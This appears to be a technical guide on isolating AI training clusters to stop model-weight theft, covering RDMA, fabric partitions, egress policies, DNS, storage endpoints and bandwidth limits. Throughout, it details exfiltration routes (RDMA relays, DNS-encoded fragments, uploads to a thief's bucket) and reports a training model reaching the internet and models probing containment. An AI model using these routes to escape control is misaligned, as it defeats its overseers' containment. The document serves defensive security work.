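Network plugins usually filter traffic in the kernel, the core of the node's operating system. An ordinary program asks the kernel to send some data, the kernel turns the data into packets, and the plugin's filters check them on the way out. An RDMA program needs the kernel for the set-up but not for the transfer. You, Seo and colleagues, in *RDNet*, a paper from the INFOCOM 2026 networking conference, describe the steps. Suppose trainer A sends data to trainer B:

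1. A's program asks its network card for a *queue pair*, one queue for sending and one for receiving. This is the RDMA counterpart of a socket.
2. The program registers a *memory region*, a part of the machine's memory that the card may then access directly.
3. It creates a completion queue, in which the card reports finished transfers.
4. B's program does the same. The two programs exchange the numbers of their queue pairs and the addresses of their memory regions, usually over TCP, and connect the queue pairs.
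5. A's program puts a request in its send queue and alerts the card by writing to one of the card's registers.
6. A's card fetches the data from memory and sends it. B's card writes it into B's memory and returns an acknowledgment, and A's card reports that the transfer is complete.

The kernel handles the requests that create and connect queue pairs, but it does little to restrict them. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that the kernel's built-in RDMA hooks can control access to network partitions but cannot authorize individual queue pairs. From step 5 on, the program and the card communicate directly, so the traffic bypasses any packet filter in the kernel.

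`weights-strict` could block the TCP connection in step 4 if B were a forbidden destination. But the programs only need to exchange a few numbers, and if they cooperate, they could do that through a shared storage volume instead.

RDMA also lets the receiver start the transfer. Once A's program registers memory and shares the address, B can read that memory without involving A's processor. Compromised code in a trainer could therefore register the memory that holds the weights and let another machine read them.

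RDMA runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet. On Ethernet it usually uses RoCEv2, which wraps data in UDP packets. A switch or an outside firewall can filter these packets, but the network card builds them without going through the node's kernel.

### Extra interfaces that carry ordinary traffic

A training pod may also have a second interface for ordinary IP traffic. This traffic passes through the kernel, but the standard NetworkPolicy may still not apply to it, because the plugin that enforces the policy often manages only the pod's main interface. DRANET's *GKE and GPUDirect RDMA with DRA* describes a setup in which each Google A4 machine has nine extra interfaces, eight for RDMA and one for ordinary traffic. The setup's firewall rule for the ordinary interface accepts all TCP, UDP and ICMP traffic from 192.168.0.0/16.

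On OpenShift, a virtual card with RDMA turned on still works as a normal network device, according to Red Hat's *Configuring interface-level network sysctl settings*. An administrator who gives a pod such a card has to close both the RDMA route and the ordinary network route.

MultiNetworkPolicy can block ordinary traffic on a pod's additional networks. Red Hat's *MultiNetworkPolicy* reference describes it as otherwise identical to NetworkPolicy, so a second policy can allow traffic that the first one blocks. According to Red Hat's *Hardware networks*, OpenShift's support for it on SR-IOV networks is a technology preview and excludes programs that use DPDK, a toolkit for handling packets without the kernel. RDMA also bypasses the kernel, so a MultiNetworkPolicy that forbids all egress would probably not stop an RDMA transfer on the same card.

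GKE uses the ordinary NetworkPolicy object for this purpose, with an annotation that names the network. Following Google Cloud's *Set up multi-network network policies*, an administrator could restrict trainers on a second network called `data-network` like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: weights-strict-data
  namespace: weights-training
  annotations:
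    networking.gke.io/network: data-network
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      egress-profile: weights
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          egress-profile: weights
```

The feature requires Dataplane V2. Google does not support CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy on pods with several networks, because the policy would affect all of a pod's connections, including those on networks it was not meant for. This restriction affects clusters that use GPUDirect-TCPX, because their pods have several interfaces, and these clusters cannot use ClusterNetworkPolicy instead.

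### Checking RDMA calls inside the pod

You et al. built RDNet, a plugin that runs alongside the main plugin and checks RDMA calls. They assume that the control plane, nodes and hardware are trustworthy and that an attacker has taken over a program in a container. Compromised code in a trainer would be in the same position. RDNet is meant to stop the attacker from contacting forbidden machines over RDMA or using more than a set share of the network card's resources.

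In a demonstration of what existing plugins miss, a malicious client opened RDMA connections to a server without completing any exchange. After 1,017 connections the server could accept no more, and neither side's kernel could detect the excess requests. The paper also says that plugins cannot identify which machines a container communicates with, but it argues this from RDMA's design and does not test it separately.

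Programs normally use RDMA through a standard library called libibverbs. Before a container starts, RDNet finds the relevant functions in the container's copy of the library and inserts an instruction that diverts each call to a checking program. If a call violates the administrator's policy, RDNet returns an error or kills the program that made it.

On two servers with a 40 Gb/s link, these checks increased latency by less than 5% on average, compared with 23.3% for a version that ran them in the kernel. The checks slowed small messages more, because one thread could make at most 1.3 million checked calls per second. With a single thread, RDNet needed 4 KB messages to fill the link, while unchecked writes filled it at just over 1 KB. Training jobs exchange much of their data in large messages, so this should have little effect on them.

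In one test, RDNet killed a client that tried to create more than five queue pairs. In another, it let a client read a server's memory but blocked it from writing. Neither test restricted which machines a container could contact, which is the restriction that matters most for protecting weights. RDNet's design allows such a rule to be applied when a program connects its queue pair to another. The rule would have to apply then, because once the queue pairs are connected, a remote machine can read the trainer's memory without the trainer making any further call.

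The main weakness is that the checks run inside the program they are meant to restrict. RDNet's control software inspects the container's memory from the host and kills the container if someone has tampered with the checks. System-call filters are meant to stop set-up requests that bypass the library. To transfer data without the library, an attacker would have to write a driver for that model of card, which You and colleagues consider highly impractical. This may be optimistic, because the standard library is open source and an attacker could start from a modified copy. An AI agent that writes code well might be able to do this without much difficulty.

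Wang and colleagues intercept calls at the same library to stop one container from exhausting a shared card. They describe their system as resource containment, not a security boundary, because a program can skip or overwrite a check in its own memory. Code in the pod could not overwrite a supervisor outside the container, but they rejected that design because it would add 20 to 35 microseconds to each new connection. That delay is small for a training job, which creates most of its connections at the start and keeps them. Even 10,000 connections would add at most 0.35 seconds.

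### Virtual networks on Slingshot

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network, that puts the checks in the network card's driver and the switches, where code in a pod can't reach them.

Slingshot divides its traffic into virtual networks, each identified by a number called a VNI. An administrator can configure the switches to carry a packet within a virtual network only if both the sending and receiving cards have access to that network. On each node, the card's driver controls which programs may use which VNI.

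The driver normally identifies a program by its user or group ID. This doesn't work for containers, because a program can change its ID inside one, and Kubernetes runs all containers as the same user on the node. Friese and colleagues changed the driver to check the program's *network namespace* instead. This is the Linux mechanism that gives each pod its own network, and is unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces. A program inside a container cannot change the namespace's number.

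An engineer requests a virtual network by adding the annotation `vni: true` to a Job. A controller then reserves an unused virtual network identifier (VNI) for that Job. As each pod starts, a plugin reads the number of the pod's network namespace, fetches the VNI, and tells the driver to let that namespace use that VNI. If the plugin cannot get a VNI, the pod fails to launch. NetworkPolicy, by contrast, leaves a pod open by default if no policy selects it.

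Pods from different Jobs cannot communicate over Slingshot unless the Jobs name the same *VNI claim*, an object that lets several Jobs share a virtual network. After a Job ends, the controller waits 30 seconds before reusing its VNI. The plugin also limits pod shutdown to 30 seconds, so a leftover pod cannot end up in another Job's network.

In tests on two nodes, throughput and latency stayed within 1% of their values without the integration, and the researchers attribute the differences to normal variation. They also measured the extra time between submitting a job and its start. They call this job admission overhead, though it covers much more than the API server's admission stage. The median delay rose by 3.5% when they submitted up to 10 jobs per second and by 1.6% with 500 submitted at once. They measured only how the isolation affects performance and did not try to break it.

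A hostNetwork exception could undermine this arrangement because the pod shares the node's network namespace, and the driver cannot distinguish it from other programs there. A VNI open to every program, like the one used in the comparison runs without the integration, could also undermine it. An administrator would have to remove any such VNI from a cluster that holds weights.

### Partitions on InfiniBand and Ethernet

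InfiniBand has *partitions*, each with a number called a P_Key. The subnet manager, the software that configures the network, assigns ports to them. A port outside a partition cannot exchange traffic with its members, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions*, and a misconfigured host cannot get around this. Programs can use only the partitions assigned to their port, according to NVIDIA's description of security profiles for these networks. The Bare Metal Cloud profile turns on partitions, but fully protecting the keys that guard the network's management commands requires the stricter Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile.

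A port can be a full or a limited member of a partition. Full members can communicate with every member, and limited members only with full ones. If all ports are full members of the default partition, they can reach each other through it regardless of any other partitions. NVIDIA therefore recommends limited membership by default. In its deployment guide for the Network Operator, however, NVIDIA asks for full membership by default (`defmember=full`) in partitions that pods use through SR-IOV. An administrator who follows both guides should check that the trainers' ports are still limited members of the default partition.

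Partitions can separate pods only if each pod has its own virtual card. A program called ib-kubernetes adds each virtual card to the partition named in its pod's network configuration, and each pod can join only one partition. NVIDIA also has a plugin that shares one card among pods, up to 63 in the sample configuration. Partitions cannot separate those pods because they share a port. ib-kubernetes stores its login for the partition management software in a Kubernetes Secret, and anyone who can read that Secret may be able to move a machine into the trainers' partition.

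On Ethernet, operators can separate groups of machines with *VRFs*, independent routing tables on the same equipment. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes a system that keeps these tables on a processor attached to each server's network card. VRFs cannot reach each other by default, and a server whose configuration is unknown stays on an administrative network that carries no user traffic. A simpler option is a VLAN, a tag that separates traffic on shared Ethernet links. Red Hat's *Configuring an SR-IOV Ethernet network attachment* says that OpenShift adds no tag by default, so administrators must set one if they want this separation.

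Separating the network between servers does not isolate jobs that use GPUs in the same server. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, warns that operators must also isolate GPUs inside each server. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, lets all GPUs in an NVLink partition share memory. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* says the connected group can be as large as a full NVL72 rack. NVIDIA's system marks a new server as ready only after applying the settings for every network the server requested. The simplest precaution for jobs that hold weights is to give them whole servers, and whole racks where NVLink connects the rack.

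| Control | Traffic it limits | Where it acts | Can code in the pod avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNetworkPolicy | IP traffic on extra interfaces | Node's kernel | Yes, by using RDMA if the pod has it |
| RDNet | RDMA calls | Inside the pod's program | Possibly, without the standard library |
| Slingshot VNI | RDMA | Card driver and switches | No |
| InfiniBand partition | All InfiniBand traffic | The fabric | No |
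| VRF | Ethernet traffic between servers, including RoCEv2 | Switches or network cards | No, except through GPU links inside the server |

The last column assumes that the administrator has configured each control correctly and that the pod cannot take over its node.

### What an admission rule can check

An admission rule cannot inspect the fabric, but it can control how a pod gets access to it. With NVIDIA's Network Operator, a pod names its extra networks in an annotation and requests a card as a resource. With DRANET, it names a template for a device claim. This policy allows one approved name for each:

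```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: restrict-fabric.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/status"]
  variables:
  - name: notes
    expression: object.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})
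  - name: networks
    expression: >-
      variables.notes[?'k8s.v1.cni.cncf.io/networks'].orValue('')
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.networks == '' ||
      variables.networks.split(',').all(n, n == 'weights-fabric')
    message: "the only extra network allowed is weights-fabric"
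  - expression: >-
      !('v1.multus-cni.io/default-network' in variables.notes)
    message: "pods may not replace their main network"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?resourceClaims.orValue([]).all(c,
        c.?resourceClaimTemplateName.orValue('') == 'weights-rdma')
    message: "the only device claim allowed is weights-rdma"
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
        c.?resources.?limits.orValue({}).all(r,
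          r in ['cpu', 'memory', 'ephemeral-storage',
                'nvidia.com/gpu', 'nvidia.com/mlnxnics']))
    message: "the pod requests a device that is not approved"
```

The first validation lets a pod list `weights-fabric` any number of times, since a pod with eight cards may list it eight times. It rejects a name with a namespace prefix, such as `default/weights-fabric`, which could refer to a different network. The second blocks an annotation that Multus, the plugin that adds the extra interfaces, uses to let a pod replace its main network. Without this check, an insider might be able to move the pod's ordinary traffic to a network that `weights-strict` does not cover.

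The last validation lists permitted resources because a pod can request a card without naming a network. It would also catch a mistake in NVIDIA's example, which defines the resource as `mlnxnics` but requests `mlnxics` in the pod.

The policy needs a binding for `weights-training`. Administrators should add the binding before the first job runs, because the policy also rejects updates to existing pods that break the rules. Platforms that use other annotations need their own version of the policy. On Slingshot, the request is made in the Job's `vni` annotation, so a rule for Jobs would check that the value is either `true` or the name of an approved claim.

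These checks cover names, but the settings that matter are in other objects. The P_Key is in the NetworkAttachmentDefinition that describes `weights-fabric`. Someone who can edit that object could change the trainers' partition, and every pod specification would still pass. Device claims have the same problem. In DRANET's example, the device class covers every network card that DRANET manages, and a line in the claim template narrows the request to RDMA cards. If someone removed that line, a trainer could also receive an ordinary interface.

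The `job-submitter` role shown earlier gives engineers no write access to either object, and administrators should check that no other role does. An admission rule could also read the NetworkAttachmentDefinition as a parameter. The definition stores its settings as JSON in a single text field, so the safest test is to compare the whole text with an approved version.

### When another machine on the fabric has a route out

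Suppose the GPU network has no connection to the outside, but a trainer shares a partition with an evaluation server whose pods can reach the internet through their ordinary interface. An attacker who controls code on both machines can register the trainer's memory that holds the weights, read it from the evaluation server over RDMA, and upload it. `weights-strict` does not prevent this, because it does not apply to the RDMA read and does not select the pod that uploads the weights.

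An insider who can submit two jobs may be able to set up such a relay. *Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) assumes a similar attacker, who controls containers on two machines and connects them by RoCEv2. That attack exhausts a network card's resources rather than stealing data, but a relay would need the same kind of connection. The relay could also save the weights and upload them slowly after the trainer has finished, so watching the trainer's own internet traffic would not reveal the theft.

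Every pod that can reach a trainer over the fabric should therefore have the trainer's egress limits, even if it has no reason to load the weights. The easiest way to do this is to reserve a partition for jobs with those limits and put evaluation servers, notebooks and other teams' jobs elsewhere. If the partition includes a node's own port, the node's system software can use the partition too, so the node also needs a firewall or a cloud network with no route out.

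Administrators should check whether the fabric has a route to outside networks. InfiniBand can carry ordinary IP traffic, and a single machine that forwards packets between the fabric and another network is enough to create such a route. NVIDIA's sample address pools for extra networks list a gateway at 192.168.0.1, so administrators should also check what, if anything, is at that address.

Partition membership can also change while a job is running. NVIDIA's controller compares each partition's members with the intended list every 60 seconds by default, removes machines that don't belong, and reports how many it found. At 200 Gb/s, a machine could copy 1.5 TB between checks. Restricting who can change partitions is therefore more important than detecting changes, and administrators should investigate any unexpected member as a possible sign of theft.

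Storage servers are harder to separate. Trainers often need fast access to them over the same fabric, and the servers may also copy data to other sites or serve users on the company network. If a trainer can write to a volume that a less restricted machine can read, the trainer can pass the weights to that machine without contacting it.

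## Which outbound connections does a job need, and how are the rest closed?

A training job needs few destinations outside its own pods, and the cluster can provide most of them. The job has to exchange data between workers, look up names, save *checkpoints* (copies of the weights used to resume after a failure) and report its progress. An administrator can permit those connections individually and block everything else. However, some of these services forward requests to the internet, so a job limited to internal services may still be able to reach the internet through them.

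OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Admission policies control containers' privileges and network access, and the network blocks outbound traffic except to destinations on an allowlist.

### What a job connects to

| Destination | Can the cluster provide it? | What the pod's rule should name |
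|---|---|---|
| Other workers | Yes | The label `egress-profile: weights` |
| Name resolution | Yes | The resolver's namespace and label, port 53 |
| Checkpoint storage | Sometimes | The storage pods' label, or one private address and port |
| Packages and datasets | Yes, from a mirror | The mirror's namespace, label and port |
| Container images | Yes, from an internal registry | Nothing, because the node downloads them |
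| Logs | Yes, through a collector | The collector's namespace, label and port |
| Cloud metadata service | No | Nothing in most cases |

An inference job needs mostly the same outbound connections. It answers users on connections that a gateway opens, so it needs an ingress rule that allows traffic from the gateway. It also needs one for monitoring systems that fetch measurements from it.

A mirror keeps copies of public packages inside the cluster, but many mirrors fetch missing packages from the public source on request. That fetch includes the package's name, so compromised code could send data out by putting it in the name. Administrators should fill the mirror from an approved list and configure it to return an error for anything else. A log collector that forwards records to an outside company can also carry data out of the cluster.

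The cloud metadata service gives programs on a machine information about that machine, usually at 169.254.169.254. It often also provides credentials for the machine's cloud identity, which might let a trainer reach storage that its own account cannot. Kubernetes' *Admin Network Policy (ANP)* lists blocking metadata servers as one use of cluster-wide policies. Some clusters, including many on GKE, use the same address to give each pod its own cloud identity. On those clusters, the administrator may have to allow access to the address, after checking that a pod receives only its own credentials.

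An administrator who doesn't know what a job contacts can find out by running it with dummy weights. On GKE, network policy logging records every connection that a policy allows or denies, and Google Cloud says that the log entry for a connection denied by a ClusterNetworkPolicy identifies that policy.

### Building the policy from a complete denial

The new version of `weights-strict` keeps its name, selector and ingress rules. Its egress part starts empty:

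```yaml
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      egress-profile: weights
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  egress: []
```

At this point a trainer can open connections only to itself and its node. It can't look up a name, so even a program that needs nothing else may fail with a confusing error. Four rules restore what the job needs:

```yaml
  egress:
  # 1. Other workers
  - to:
    - podSelector:
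        matchLabels:
          egress-profile: weights
  # 2. Name resolution
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: weights-services
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: resolver
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  # 3. Package mirror and log collector
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
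        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: weights-services
      podSelector:
        matchExpressions:
        - key: app
          operator: In
          values: [package-mirror, log-collector]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
  # 4. Checkpoint storage
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

Rule 1 lists no ports because NCCL normally chooses its ports when it starts. The rule also lets trainers from different jobs connect to each other, since a NetworkPolicy can't refer to "pods of the same Job". To separate jobs, a developer has to write a policy for each one and remove Rule 1.

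The second rule replaces the earlier rule for the cluster's ordinary DNS servers in `kube-system`. The administrator has to edit the existing policy, because adding another policy would leave the old permission in place.

The port in rule 3 is the one the pods listen on, which can differ from the port of the Service in front of them. Anyone who can create pods in `weights-services` could give a pod the label `app: log-collector` and receive data from every trainer, so only administrators should have that permission. The pods there also need their own policy that gives them no internet access.

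Rule 4 permits a single address, which stands for a private connection to a storage service outside the cluster. The same address needs a `Pass` rule above the `Deny` in `weights-no-internet`:

```yaml
  - name: pass-checkpoint-storage
    action: Pass
    to:
    - networks: ["10.20.0.15/32"]
```

An admission rule that rejects address ranges in NetworkPolicies needs the same exception. A trainer's connection to 10.20.0.15 on port 443 then gets past the Admin tier and matches rule 4, while the `Deny` blocks the same connection to 10.20.0.16. A query to the old DNS servers gets past the Admin tier because those servers are pods, but no rule in `weights-strict` matches it any more, so the plugin drops it.

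### How name resolution can carry data out

Compromised code in a trainer can leak weights through DNS queries. It looks up a name such as `4f9a07.thief.example`, where the first part is a fragment of the weights. The cluster's resolver has no record of the name, so it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the name server for `thief.example`, where the thief reads the fragment. Each query carries little data, but the code can send many. The trainer contacts only the cluster's DNS server on port 53, as its policy allows.

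In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

Blocking suspicious names is unreliable, since a thief can register new domains and make the fragments look like ordinary words. A resolver for jobs that hold weights can instead answer a fixed set of names and forward nothing. This configuration for CoreDNS, the DNS server that most Kubernetes clusters use, covers names inside the cluster and one storage address:

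```
cluster.local:53 {
    kubernetes cluster.local
}
checkpoints.internal:53 {
    hosts {
        10.20.0.15 checkpoints.internal
    }
}
```

CoreDNS refuses every other query because its configuration has no `forward` line, which would normally send unknown names to an outside resolver. The network policy for CoreDNS should also block outbound DNS, so that restoring the line by mistake doesn't let queries out again.

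Trainer pods need to be configured to use this resolver. Their pod template can set `dnsPolicy: None` and list the resolver's address under `dnsConfig`, and a mutating admission policy can add both settings. Without them, the pod queries the ordinary DNS servers, `weights-strict` blocks the queries, and the job fails without exposing anything.

Some clusters also run a DNS cache on every node. A pod can always connect to its own node, so it may be able to query the cache even if `weights-strict` doesn't allow it. If the cache forwards unknown names, the pod's DNS queries can again leave the cluster. Administrators should test this by looking up an outside name from a test pod, once through the configured resolver and once through the cache's address.

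### Rules by address, by domain name, or through a proxy

A rule that names an address works well for a private storage connection, whose address rarely changes. Public services are harder to allow by address because they often change addresses or use thousands of them. Allowing all of a cloud provider's published addresses would be simple but unsafe, because a thief could rent a machine at one of them.

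ClusterNetworkPolicy can specify a domain instead, in its `domainNames` field. Kubernetes restricts this field to `Accept` rules in the Admin tier and recommends a `Deny` with lower precedence to block all other destinations. An administrator could place such an `Accept` rule above the `Deny` in `weights-no-internet`, but it would open the domain to every pod in `weights-training`, even if `weights-strict` doesn't allow it.

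The plugin still filters by address. In the reference implementation, an agent on each node intercepts DNS answers sent over UDP and records which addresses belong to which names. It keeps each record for 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the expiry time in the answer. When a pod opens a connection, the agent checks whether the destination address belongs to an allowed name.

Many websites share IP addresses, especially behind content delivery networks, so a rule that allows one site also lets a job connect to the others at the same address. The job also has to look up the allowed name, so its resolver must forward at least some queries outside the cluster. If the plugin's agent accepted DNS answers from any machine, a forged answer could pair an allowed name with an attacker's address. An administrator should confirm that the plugin accepts answers only from the cluster's resolver.

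Domain rules can also be slow. The reference implementation normally inspects traffic only for pods that a NetworkPolicy selects, but once an administrator enables cluster-wide policies, it sends all traffic on the node through a program outside the kernel. Timing a checkpoint upload before relying on these rules would show whether the delay is acceptable.

Google's equivalent, FQDNNetworkPolicy, is in the same tier as NetworkPolicies. `weights-no-internet` therefore blocks the connection before the plugin evaluates the domain rule. The administrator would have to pass the service's addresses in the Admin tier, which brings back the problem the domain rule was supposed to solve.

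A *proxy* is a server that makes connections on a job's behalf. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a NetworkPolicy can't force traffic through a common gateway, but an administrator can get a similar result by allowing the proxy as the job's only outside route. Programs can then connect outside only if they use the proxy. The proxy looks up outside names, so the job's resolver doesn't have to forward queries for them.

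A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can read little more than the hostname a program requests. One that does can check the whole request, including which storage account it concerns, but the job then has to trust the proxy's certificate, which some programs reject.

| | Address rule | Domain rule | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Address and port | Whether DNS linked the address to an allowed name | The requested name, or the whole request if it decrypts |
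| Does the job need outside DNS? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it separate two sites at one address? | No | No | Reliably only if it decrypts |

The proxy has an internet connection and accepts requests from the jobs it is meant to contain, so a flaw in it could give them that connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. For a proxy, that means a separate firewall that limits where the proxy can connect.

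Address rules for private connections seem the best default for jobs that hold weights. A decrypting proxy makes sense for the few outside services that have no private connection. Domain rules are easier to set up than a proxy, but they suit these jobs poorly because they depend on outside DNS.

### When the storage service also serves the thief

Large cloud storage services serve many customers from the same addresses, so a training job that is allowed to reach the service to save a checkpoint may also be able to reach a thief's storage account. Compromised code can bring the thief's credentials with it, or a signed link that permits an upload without credentials. The permissions on the developer's own storage don't prevent this, because the request never involves that storage. A rule that filters by address can't allow one upload and block the other, and neither can a rule that filters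 by domain name if both accounts use the same one.

The cloud provider can tell them apart, because it has to know which account a request is for. On AWS, a private network can reach the S3 storage service through an *endpoint*, and an administrator can attach a policy to it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
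    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-checkpoints/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"}
    }
  }]
}
```

`Principal: "*"` accepts any credentials, so the policy restricts only the destination. Requests can reach only the `weights-checkpoints` bucket, and only if it belongs to the developer's account. AWS therefore refuses an upload to the thief's bucket even if the thief's credentials are valid. Without a custom policy, the endpoint allows access to every bucket.

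Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around a developer's projects and can block requests from inside it to storage outside. On Azure, a private endpoint connects to one storage account rather than the whole storage service. Each of these controls works only if the job can't reach the public version of the service by another route.

According to its 2024 description, OpenAI used private links to reach the storage that holds its research weights. It used such links wherever providers offered them, to avoid needing internet routes and to keep its list of allowed destinations short. Access to that storage also required approval from several people, and grants expired unless someone renewed them. The approvals address a risk the network boundary does not cover, that someone copies the checkpoint from the developer's own bucket after the job has saved it there.

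### Removing the route to the internet

Every limit so far depends on software in the cluster, much of which runs on the same machine as the job. A cloud network can enforce a limit outside the machine. Nodes belong to a *subnet*, a range of addresses with a routing table that determines where the provider sends each packet. If the table has no route to the internet and the nodes have no public addresses, the provider can't deliver a packet to 203.0.113.10, even if the node's own filters allow it.

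Machines in a private subnet can often still open connections to the internet. "Private" usually means only that they can't receive connections from it, and many private subnets have a *NAT gateway* that allows outbound connections. To block these, administrators have to remove the route to the gateway, and the IPv6 equivalent if the network has one.

Provider firewalls add a second check that code controlling the node can't switch off, because they filter the machine's traffic outside its operating system. They usually allow all outbound traffic by default, so an administrator has to replace that rule with a short list of allowed destinations, such as the other nodes, the control plane and the storage endpoint.

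The table shows which failures inside the cluster this barrier would catch, assuming no machine in the network can act as a relay.

| Failure inside the cluster | Does the missing route keep the weights off the internet? |
|---|---|
| A pod has a misspelled `egress-profile` label | Yes |
| Someone adds `debug-egress` | Yes |
| The network plugin stops enforcing policies | Yes |
| A pod uses the host's network | Yes |
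| An attacker takes over the node | Yes, unless the node's cloud credentials can change the network |
| The resolver forwards outside queries | Not necessarily |
| The storage endpoint accepts any account | No |

The last two rows involve services that the provider runs. For example, AWS's built-in resolver looks up public names even for machines in subnets with no internet route, and ordinary AWS firewall rules can't block access to it. The administrator needs AWS's separate DNS firewall to restrict queries to approved domains.

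The assumption about relays is hard to meet. A notebook server in another subnet with a NAT gateway would violate it if the trainers could reach that server. The simplest arrangement is to put jobs that hold weights on a separate network that connects to the developer's other networks only through services an administrator has approved.

This barrier can't distinguish traffic by pod or label, so it can't set different limits for a trainer and an evaluation pod on the same node. It also doesn't restrict traffic between them. The cluster's policies are still necessary for both. But a missing route is the stronger control for keeping jobs off the internet, because a mistake in a Kubernetes file can't restore it.

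### Training agents that browse

Some jobs use the web. A developer training an agent to research questions or fill in forms wants it to practice on real websites, but a website that accepts form submissions can also receive part of the weights. Kurfürst (2026), in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI labs had called cutting development off from the internet almost unworkable.

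After the September incident, OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes the new arrangement, in which models in frontier training search and browse a cached copy of the web instead of the live web. OpenAI based this rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and plans to keep it until better safeguards exist. The rule covers models in development, which may not have finished their safety training, but not customer products. Anthropic made a narrower change on 9 October, ending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

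OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes containment in sandboxed environments the safeguard for the research stage, before a model reaches staff or customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, and that a separate mechanism can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Both mechanisms limit the damage from a leak that has already started.

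OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new containment, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process). The models found flaws in the isolation software, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects and the Linux kernel. Constantin reports that the models found no easy way to escape that the monitors would miss. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own defenses, and it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

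In August OpenAI reported that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Weeks later, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the stricter environment. OpenAI gives no figure for the cost, and some of the delay came from fixing an existing environment, so a developer that designs its clusters for offline training from the start might face less cost and delay.

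A cached web fits easily into the network policy. The search index and stored pages sit behind a service in the cluster, and `weights-strict` needs one more rule that names the service's pods. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, describes OpenAI's version as indexed pages on which models practice searching, browsing and using web applications. As with the package mirror, the service has to return an error when a page is missing. If it fetched the page from the live web, the agent could send data out in the address it requests.

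Recorded pages used for training go out of date, and they can't respond to a form that nobody filled in during recording. Developers can build imitation shops or booking sites that do respond, but this takes work, and an agent may learn habits that fail on real sites. Recorded pages do stay the same between runs, which makes results easier to compare, and an agent that misbehaves on an imitation site harms nobody.

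A developer whose agent needs live web pages could run the browser and the model in separate pods. The pods that hold the weights have no internet access and send short instructions, such as which link to open, to a browser pod that has no access to the weights. A small program between them should accept only well-formed instructions and limit their size and number, so that the connection can't relay arbitrary traffic. The agent can still hide some data in its instructions, and this design doesn't prevent it from misusing the websites it visits.

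Offline training doesn't remove every connection. According to 林, OpenAI's infrastructure still needs outside links to run and monitor experiments and can't yet be physically cut off, so the company also has to limit outbound traffic and unauthorized movement between its systems.

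## How much could leave through the connections that stay open?

NetworkPolicy rules can restrict destinations, ports and protocols but not bytes or speed, so a connection meant for a few log lines a minute could carry a terabyte. ClusterNetworkPolicy can't limit bytes or speed either, so a developer needs a separate control to slow outbound traffic. Weights are large enough that stealing them over a slow connection can take days, which gives the developer time to notice.

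### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Because the weights are very large, a thief would need either a lot of bandwidth or a lot of time to copy them out. If Anthropic's systems detect unusual bandwidth use, they can block the traffic.

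Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow established practice. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic saw the controls as a step toward airgapped networks.

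In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the bandwidth controls first among ten notable protections for its "multi-terabyte" weights. They were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth controls have known gaps. None of these descriptions gives the bandwidth limit.

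Anthropic has since moved closer to isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and that it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future.

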